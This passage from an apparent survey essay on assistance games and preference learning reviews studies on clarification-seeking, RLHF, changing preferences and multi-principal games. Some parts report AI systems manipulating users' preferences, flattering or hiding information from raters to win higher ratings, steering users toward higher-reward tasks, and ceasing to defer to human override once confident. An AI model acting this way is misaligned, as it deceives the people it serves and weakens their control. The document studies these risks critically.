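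The combined model was used to compare the assistance-game assistant with two assistants trained in other ways. One learned to predict a builder's next move without seeing the plan, much as code-completion tools predict the next line. The other received further training to imitate a human expert who was helping, which corresponds to the supervised stage before RLHF in chatbot training. Neither built more than about 3 per cent of the house, while the assistance-game assistant built 26 per cent.

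In the trial with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5, the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and somebody removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

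The trial shows that an assistant trained against a fixed human model can help people it has not worked with before, at least in a task with clear rules. But the participants had a plan to follow, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Training also relied on a large collection of known goals and an exact score for each, which a designer would not have when building an assistant to help with somebody's career.

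### What theory can promise

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed human model and lets both players learn over many rounds. In each round, the person sees what she currently wants and acts, the assistant responds after seeing only her action, and both receive the same reward. Her wishes may change from round to round, but not in response to what has happened in the game. Unlike the machine in the original game, this assistant then sees how large the reward was.

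Even this game has too many pairs of policies to check one by one. With ten possible wishes and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. The menu lists the assistant's response to each action the person can take, and she picks the entry that suits her current wish. A new entry adds less to a long menu than to a short one, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

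They prove that the players can learn to earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the guarantee is about 0.57. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Halving the average shortfall from this guarantee takes about 16 times as many rounds, but four times as many are enough if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new strategy through her actions.

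The theorem requires the person to run an algorithm that computes a good joint plan, play her half of it and change strategy rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant's task is easier, since many standard learning algorithms will do. The theorem is a limited guide to helping ordinary people because it specifies how the person must behave instead of describing how people actually behave.

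Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider a different kind of competence, that of a person who thinks one step ahead about how a robot will interpret her. In their example, two building blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

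Suppose the robot starts out 80 per cent sure that she wants the tall shape, but she wants the wide one:

1. She puts a block at the side. A robot that takes her literally reasons that this is the only sensible move for the wide shape and one of two equally good moves for the tall one.
2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the wide shape rises from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third.
3. The robot still thinks the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top.
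4. If she had started on top instead, the robot would have become certain of the tall shape and put its block at the side.

If the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below one third, it builds the tall shape whatever she does. Making her more rational does not help.

A robot that expects her to think about its reaction does better. It imagines her facing a literal robot that sometimes errs, with a β of 1. Her expected points are then:

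| Her move | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start by placing a block on top, because that removes the literal robot's uncertainty about the goal. A block at the side therefore signals the wide shape, and the robot completes it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies if every goal has its own signal and signalling sacrifices nothing. Checking the condition and finding the signals take about as long as solving the task with a known goal. But the proof covers a person who is perfectly rational in the limit. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1, placing a block at the side raises the robot's probability for the wide shape only from 20 to 31 per cent, and the robot still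 builds the wrong shape. With a β of 5, the probability rises to 71 per cent.

She may also not be signalling. Someone who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot will start at the side half the time, and a robot designed for people who signal will then build the wide shape. If 80 per cent of people want the tall shape, a literal robot scores an average of 1.6 points whether or not they signal. The robot designed for signallers averages 2 points with people who signal and 1.2 with people who don't, so it does better only if more than half of people signal.

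This risk led Milli and Dragan to favour literal interpretation. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot that expects signals responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block example, a person who learns how this robot works can always get the shape she wants, whereas practice would not help her with the literal robot.

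### Asking or acting

An assistant that converses can avoid much of this guesswork by asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat a conversation as an assistance game and use language models to decide when a question is worthwhile. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
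2. It drafts possible actions and possible questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the user's answer under each interpretation, updates the scores, and estimates how good its best action would then be.
4. It subtracts the burden on the user of reading the question and writing an answer.
5. It asks if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting at once.

Suppose a user says "Book a table for Friday", and the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to her meaning dinner and 0.4 to lunch. The right booking is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, and answering a question subtracts 0.1. Booking dinner at once has an expected value of 0.6, while asking first has a value of 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if she can correct a wrong booking, which also subtracts 0.1, the expected value of booking dinner at once rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should book without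 asking.

In many earlier methods, the assistant keeps asking whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty about the user, until that uncertainty is low enough. Such an assistant might ask about the user's favourite cuisine even when only one restaurant has a free table.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user, a language model that knows the true intention. The assistant predicts the user's answers with a separate internal model, because access to the simulator would give it a perfect model of the user. They report that REVOIR also coped with an inattentive simulated user. But the simulator and the internal model are both language models, and Liu and colleagues found that language models expected people to be more rational than they are. The test would not reveal an error that both models share.

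In one task, REVOIR planned meals for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 per cent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

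Another task was to answer ambiguous questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on corrections and asked for less clarification overall, while the other methods asked for more. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and it has not been tested with real users.

### When today's models ask

Without such a method, language models often act on requests that they have not understood. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes pieces that only the model can see. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on 3.5 to 16.7 per cent of instructions. When asked directly, the models reported more uncertainty as instructions became vaguer. But their reported uncertainty barely changed when similar-looking pieces were present, although these pieces raised the error rate from 19 to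 50 per cent.

People did not compensate for this. In a study with 210 participants, those who saw only the model's usual message, not the board, accepted 78 per cent of its wrong moves. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the moves that were actually wrong, they accepted 36 per cent. Expressing doubt whenever the model reported high uncertainty did not improve their decisions, because its reported uncertainty did not reliably predict its errors. The participants judged recorded exchanges, so they could not ask the model their own questions.

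Other tests tell models explicitly that they may ask:

- Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, had models pick one of three coloured grids from a person's description. GPT-5-mini asked about 13 per cent of the descriptions, mostly harder ones. The larger of two Qwen models asked about 24 per cent, but only 42 per cent of its questions were relevant to the task, and the answers did not make it more accurate.
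- Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, removed details from half of a set of tasks and had each model rate how incomplete the request was, separately from its confidence in its next action. GPT-5.1 asked about roughly half of the incomplete household requests but only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests. GLM-4.7 asked about 61 and 83 per cent. Across five models, the separate rating made requests for clarification more accurate than a single confidence score did, but average task success fell slightly, from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent.

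An assistant may be right to ask the user few questions, because the information it lacks may be available elsewhere. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 steps in simulated customer-service tasks. In 89.1 per cent of them, the relevant information was a fact the assistant could check itself, such as a ticket number or an airline's rules. In the other 10.9 per cent, it was something only the user could supply, such as what she meant by a "later" flight.

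In their method, a model lists several interpretations of the user's goal. If these lead to different next steps, the assistant asks the user. If the next step is uncertain even under a single interpretation, it consults its records. With a small model, this raised the success rate from 17.4 to 28.2 per cent, more than asking alone or consulting records alone.

### Whether human feedback already makes the change

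Rohin Shah thinks that training from human feedback has already replaced the hand-written rewards that Russell objected to. The reward comes from raters' comparisons, so nobody has to state the objective in advance.

The main argument on the other side also comes from Shah. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which he published with Russell, Dragan and others in 2020, contrasts assistance with methods that first learn a reward and then optimise it. Once optimisation begins, the learned reward is as fixed as a hand-written one. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer long answers and the rest prefer short ones. The fitted reward will favour long answers, and a system that maximises it will give them to everybody. A system playing an assistance game would treat each new user's preference as unknown and look for evidence of it.

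A chatbot trained on a fixed reward can still learn to ask questions. If raters like a well-chosen question, the learned reward will favour asking it, and the chatbot can adapt to what a user has written earlier in the conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues make the narrower criticism that developers usually collect comparisons between single replies, so raters may prefer a confident guess to a question whose benefit comes two messages later.

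Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots on whole conversations instead. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the judge could be a set of hidden tests, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user had not noticed. Training this way would reward questions that help later in the conversation, but it still depends on a realistic simulated user and a judging standard set in advance.

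The Minecraft experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they include no assistant with full RLHF training. The researchers explain that raters would have had to compare single moves, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. Human feedback has changed where the objective comes from, but whether the assistant remains uncertain about what a particular user wants depends on how developers collect the feedback and what they reward.

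### Helping without inferring a reward

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues describe an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions influence what happens next, instead of inferring what she wants. If the office worker is walking towards two closed doors with her hands full, a robot can open both without knowing which room she wants. Earlier methods of this kind worked only on small problems. Myers and colleagues estimate empowerment with a neural network that learns how strongly a person's actions are linked to later situations, and they applied the method to Overcooked, a game in which players cook meals together.

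Such an assistant doesn't need a list of possible goals, so it can't become certain of a wrong one. But it has no way to choose between two kinds of influence when it can provide only one, and opening every door doesn't help someone who wants privacy. It also relies on people to use their influence well. The man who stays up watching videos would keep his internet connection, and the assistant would have no reason to help him get to bed.

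## People whose preferences change or are still being formed

Assistance games assume that a person has a single reward function, which stays the same throughout the game. The machine isn't given this function. It can learn about her preferences by watching her and asking questions, but nothing it does can change them.

A progress report from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, CHAI (2022), describes a machine that gets information about people's preferences while it runs. The machine can also influence those preferences. An assistant that recommends videos and plans someone's meals is likely to affect what she wants, though her preferences would also change to some extent without it.

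### Which self to serve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman called Alice who, for health reasons, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are sincere, so the assistant could not work out which one to follow just by learning her preferences more accurately.

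Russell, who co-wrote the paper with Dragan and others, had already asked whether a machine should serve a person as she is this year or as she will be next year. He had also warned that a machine trained to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Alice's assistant might satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health than by urging her to eat well. She would end up content with her fast food, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

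The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a changing person somewhat like a group. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that she act on a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose a healthy meal is worth 10 to the earlier Alice and 2 to the later one, while fast food is worth 0 to the earlier Alice and 9 to the later one. With equal weights, the healthy meal scores 6 and fast food 4.5. If the earlier Alice's weight falls below about 0.41, fast food scores higher. The proposal therefore needs a way to set the weights and to compare how strongly different selves want things. A machine that can influence Alice also affects which later self is included in the average.

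### Eight objectives for a changing person

Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to cover such cases by replacing its single reward function with a set, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences, because current methods of learning rewards cannot separate them. Each action by the machine may change the world, the person's cognitive state, or both. If some policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have, the machine can safely follow it. Otherwise the designer must decide which of those reward functions should count.

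In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values the next showing at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his old self. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Who judges | Never show | Always show |
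|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the opposite pattern. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could push him into it, after which he would hate the life. Carroll and colleagues work out what a machine would do in both cases under eight objectives:

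| Objective | Whose preferences count | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person's at each moment | yes | no |
| Final | the person's at the end | yes | yes, except at the last step |
| Initial | the person's at the start | no | yes |
| Natural shifts | those he would have had at each moment without the machine | no | yes |
| Constrained real-time | the person's at each moment, but the machine may not alter how they develop | no | no |
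| Myopic | the person's now, looking one step ahead | no, unless he already believes them | yes |
| Privileged | one set that the designer picks | depends on the set | depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | all the sets he could come to have, none of which may rate the result below having no machine | no | no |

The real-time and final objectives both reward the machine for manipulating Bob. The final objective is worse because it does so even when there is only one step. It also gives no weight to the objection of Bob's original self.

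If the machine relies on Bob's initial preferences, it gains nothing by giving him new ones. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he drifts back to his old views. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because he would ask for more of the same each time. If the machine relies on Derek's initial preferences, it will pursue his ambition for ever, however miserable he becomes.

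Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone. A third example shows what this caution prevents. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more nudges, even on days when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob, so any general rule based only on the numbers that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana.

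ParetoUD does allow the machine some influence over a person's preferences. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The machine can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD is designed to avoid harm to any of his selves, but it permits this because the result rates higher than the machine doing nothing under every set of preferences he could have. Once anxious, though, Charlie rates his situation at −5 per step, down from −1.

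A critic might say that the numbers in Bob's case are wrong. If he truly hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first showing at −1,000, and the real-time objective would protect him. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could raise his own figure until conversion was worthwhile again, and that neither self has the authority to fix the scale. Their examples are very simple, and they assume that the machine knows all the reward functions and how each action changes them. Assuming this knowledge strengthens the negative result in one respect, because the machine's difficulty does not come from a lack of information about Bob.

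### How far ahead the machine looks

Over H steps, always showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100(H − 1) under the real-time objective, and never showing them earns 10H, so converting him earns more once H reaches 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where there are two reward functions, actions have predictable effects, and the change from one reward function to the other is permanent. If the machine can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before, its best policy over a long enough period is to bring the change about. The loss from converting the person happens only once, so it is spread over more steps as the period grows.

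This seems to favour machines that plan only for the short term, which also can't carry out slow, elaborate manipulation. But short-term planning has its own dangers. A news service that plans one step ahead will serve clickbait, because readers click immediately and are disappointed only later. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The paper also compares the eight objectives with current practice, though this requires some simplification. A recommender system that earns a reward for each click roughly follows the real-time objective. RLHF is closer to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have changed their minds. A language model can therefore earn a higher rating by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

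Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective for a changing person. Designers have to choose between machines that rarely act and machines that rely on a contestable judgement about which influence is acceptable. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and pupils in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Preferences that form when somebody asks

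Even at a single moment, a person may have no settled preference for a machine to find. In experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began around 1970, people compared pairs of bets. One such pair might be an 80 per cent chance of winning 10 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of winning 80 dollars, each worth 8 dollars on average. Many people say they would rather play the bet with the likelier win, but set a higher minimum selling price for the bet with the larger prize.

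Random error doesn't explain this well, because the reversals run mostly in one direction. One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price in dollars draws attention to the amount that could be won. The person works out her preference while she answers, so the question affects the preference she arrives at. The experiment where social security numbers changed what people would pay for chocolate also suggests this.

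A robot that asks such a person to choose will infer a different reward function from one that asks her for prices. Further questions of the same type will only make each robot more confident. People do have some stable preferences. For example, the office worker would clearly rather drink her coffee than have it spilled on the floor. The problem is most serious where she has little experience, and those are often the decisions on which she would most like advice.

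Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the psychological research as evidence that people build their preferences from reasons and values. They propose a model in three stages. Suppose a woman is choosing a film:

1. *Evaluate.* She judges each film separately by several standards, such as how funny, how beautiful and how long it is.
2. *Commensurate.* She weighs these judgements against one another in a way that suits the occasion. After a hard day, humour may count for more than beauty. Some films may remain unranked.
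3. *Decide.* She picks a film that fits the resulting preferences.

A machine that recorded only her choices would learn that she likes comedies, while one that modelled all three stages could predict that she will want something different on holiday. But her choices alone may not reveal the standards she used. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply a rough understanding of words such as "funny" and "helpful" within a more structured model of how people think.

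### Norms that suit a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against four theses that they call the preferentist approach:

1. People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. A machine is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible.
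4. A machine is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as fully as possible.

They argue against the first thesis by pointing to people's systematic errors and incomplete preferences, and to the evidence that preferences are not basic. Against the second, they draw on the money-pump dispute and also argue that expected utility theory covers how an agent should pursue its preferences but hardly addresses which preferences it should have, so somebody who doesn't care about cruelty to animals can satisfy every axiom.

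Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a practical danger in building a machine that maximises one utility function across all its tasks. Suppose an assistant usually earns a reward of 9 for summarising a report and 4 for checking a proof. Within each task, these rewards encourage good work. But an assistant that maximises its total reward over the day can earn more by persuading its user to ask for summaries. They suggest giving the machine complete preferences within a task and none between different sequences of tasks, so that it has no reason to prefer one request to another. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

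Against the third thesis, they point out that the ratings used in RLHF usually measure something narrow, such as how well a reply follows an instruction. A reward function learned from them can guide the machine within that task, but it doesn't represent what would be good for the user over several years. A partial remedy is to serve her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more. This works for the visitor who has never tried coffee, but not for someone who takes up painting so that she will come to care about it, because her later preferences are different without being better informed. It also doesn't settle what to do for people who, as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum observed, have learned to want only what their poor circumstances allow.

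Preferences also depend on other people. A parent's wishes for her child, or a citizen's wish to see a rule of equality upheld, concern more than her own life. When a machine combines such preferences across a population, as the fourth thesis requires, it treats disagreements about values as if they were differences of taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that maximising the combined total is computationally intractable and can give people a reason to misreport what they want.

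"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on them. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant rather than to give its user whatever she currently prefers. A system for a narrow task, such as planning a journey, could still maximise a reward function.

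The proposal adds a way to distinguish the cases of Bob and Diana, whose numbers are identical. People expect a personal trainer to urge a reluctant client off the couch, but they don't expect a video service to change its users' politics. A norm can also set limits within a role, so that a trainer may encourage Diana but not lie to her about her health. For Alice, the norm might be that an assistant keeps to a restriction she has asked for unless she withdraws it in a way she agreed to beforehand.

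### Whether people's wants are a sufficient guide

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to the institutions that use AI. A person might join a social network for meaningful connection. The recommender system records this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each step discards part of what she cared about, so an AI system that did exactly what the company intended would still serve her badly.

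Edelman and colleagues argue that a preference ordering cannot distinguish a value from an addiction or a fad, since all three can lead to the same choice. Bernheim and Rangel allow some choices to be excluded, but excluding them requires a standard from outside the ordering. Preferences also leave out reasons. If a society stops accepting slavery, comparing its preferences before and after shows a change but gives no reason to call it progress.

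Written principles, such as the documents AI companies use to guide their chatbots, can at least mention reasons. But Edelman and colleagues object that plain text doesn't specify what a value is or how one value supports another, so a system may misapply a vague principle in a new situation. One of their examples is an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They favour "thick models of value", which give values and norms an explicit structure. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical. It also still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a value.

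Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, object to Russell's definition of intelligence. Under the standard model, a machine that pursues its ends efficiently counts as intelligent even if those ends are pointless. Russell's revision still counts it as intelligent, provided that people want those ends. Wright and Sparks argue that a really intelligent machine would also respond to reasons for and against the ends. They believe this would explain why the machine should be uncertain about people's goals. In their view, Russell's account adds that uncertainty without a clear rationale.

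Wright and Sparks are right that Russell's machine can reason about ends only by asking what people want. Whether to call such a machine intelligent is partly a matter of definition. The larger difficulty is that a machine that judges ends for itself can misjudge them. If it became sure that a user's hobby was pointless, it would have a reason to override her, much as the machine in the off-switch game stops deferring once it is sure of its plan. Wright and Sparks don't claim that machines can have full moral autonomy, and in their short paper they don't explain how a designer would test a machine's judgement of ends.

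Spizzirri instead faults the practice of fixing any description of human values and then optimising for it. *The Specification Trap* combines Berlin's claim that values lack a common measure with Hume's gap between facts and norms, which Armstrong and Mindermann had also cited. It adds that a widely used machine changes the world for which its designers described the values. For example, an assistant trained to obtain consent may win so much trust that users agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Its designers never had to consider whether this explicit approval is still consent.

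According to Spizzirri, specifying values becomes dangerous when the specification stops updating from the process it governs. This objection also applies to assistance games, because the machine keeps revising its estimate of θ but only within a set of possible reward functions fixed from the start. Spizzirri also regards the assumption that values take the form of a utility function as a moral commitment presented as a modelling choice. He accepts fixed specifications for limited, supervised tools and worries mainly about autonomous systems.

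Spizzirri claims that retraining can't keep up because new data uses old concepts. This seems too strong, since people invent new concepts and would use them in their feedback. Carroll and colleagues' results raise a different problem for a specification that stays open. If it keeps updating from people the machine influences, the converted Bob will help write the next version. Spizzirri's alternative is for machines to develop values through continued interaction, and he says that whether such machines can be built is an empirical question.

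### Replies on behalf of assistance games

One reply is to extend the machine's uncertainty by putting the person's current preferences into the state, together with probabilities for how they change, and letting the machine learn both. This makes the model of the person more realistic. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score a person's whole history, an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function can represent that choice, as long as the state records everything that has happened. The standard model can therefore handle changing preferences, but the designer still has to choose how to score the history. The most natural choice is to reward the machine according to the preferences held at each moment, which is the objective that converts Bob.

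Rohin Shah accepts part of the criticism. He agrees that a machine that literally computed the optimal strategy for an assistance game would go wrong, because the game assumes a fixed reward function and people change. Allowing very flexible preferences would have drawbacks too. The machine might learn that Alice likes sweet food in one decade and healthy food in the next, which is a poor basis for predicting what she will like in a third. But Shah values assistance games mainly as a way to think about helping, and he doesn't see why capable systems in general should share the flaw. He expects that such a system could work out how to help people who are only roughly like agents. He thinks it will be harder to make the system want to help them.

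In *Our take on CHAI's research agenda in under 1500 words*, Flint asked how a machine could help a rainforest. The plants and animals in it compete, so it has no single set of objectives, but clearing the trees plainly harms it. Flint suspected that people are also only approximately agents, and that machines may need some other model of them. Shah replied that he can make sense of helping a rainforest only by asking what it is, in effect, trying to do.

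Shah's position fits the observation that people help one another without having solved the problem of changing preferences. It is less reassuring about trained systems, because every training method scores behaviour in some way. If the score comes from users whom the system has already influenced, the system may learn to influence them even if its designers never modelled the task as an assistance game.

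A similar objection applies to role norms. Somebody has to specify what a good assistant does, or a machine has to learn it from people's judgements. Raters who mistake a confident tone for accuracy will make the same mistake when they judge whether a reply meets those norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that even strong language models struggle to reproduce human judgements on subtle moral questions. Negotiating norms also requires deciding who counts as affected and what happens if those people don't agree. However, people can state norms publicly, argue about them and revise them, which they can't easily do with a reward function that a neural network has learned.

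### Several people with conflicting goals

The original assistance game also has only one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) adds others, each with a private reward function. The designer picks a rule for combining these, such as taking their sum or the welfare of whoever is worst off, and the robot maximises the result. Each person still cares about her own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and she may gain by misleading the robot.

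Suppose two colleagues each show a robot what office temperature they like, and the robot then maintains the average. One wants 20 degrees and the other 24, so if both demonstrate honestly, the robot keeps the office at 22. If the first sets the thermostat to 16 during her demonstration, the average falls to 20, which is what she wants. Her colleague can respond by setting it to 28.

Replacing the average with another rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem to cases where people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstration itself. If a rule doesn't involve chance and gives everyone a best demonstration that doesn't depend on what the others do, it must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide.

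They also simulated two people who showed a robot paths across a small grid. The robot used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a single reward function from both people's paths. The second person did best by taking the path she really preferred when the two had similar tastes, but she did better with a misleading path when their tastes conflicted.

People have less reason to mislead the robot when they have to live with the results of their demonstrations. The colleague who sets the thermostat to 16 has to sit in a cold office, and the longer her demonstration lasts, the less she gains overall. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot let people take turns controlling it, so that each person experiences the results of their own choices. However, while one person is in control, the robot serves that person's preferences rather than the group's.
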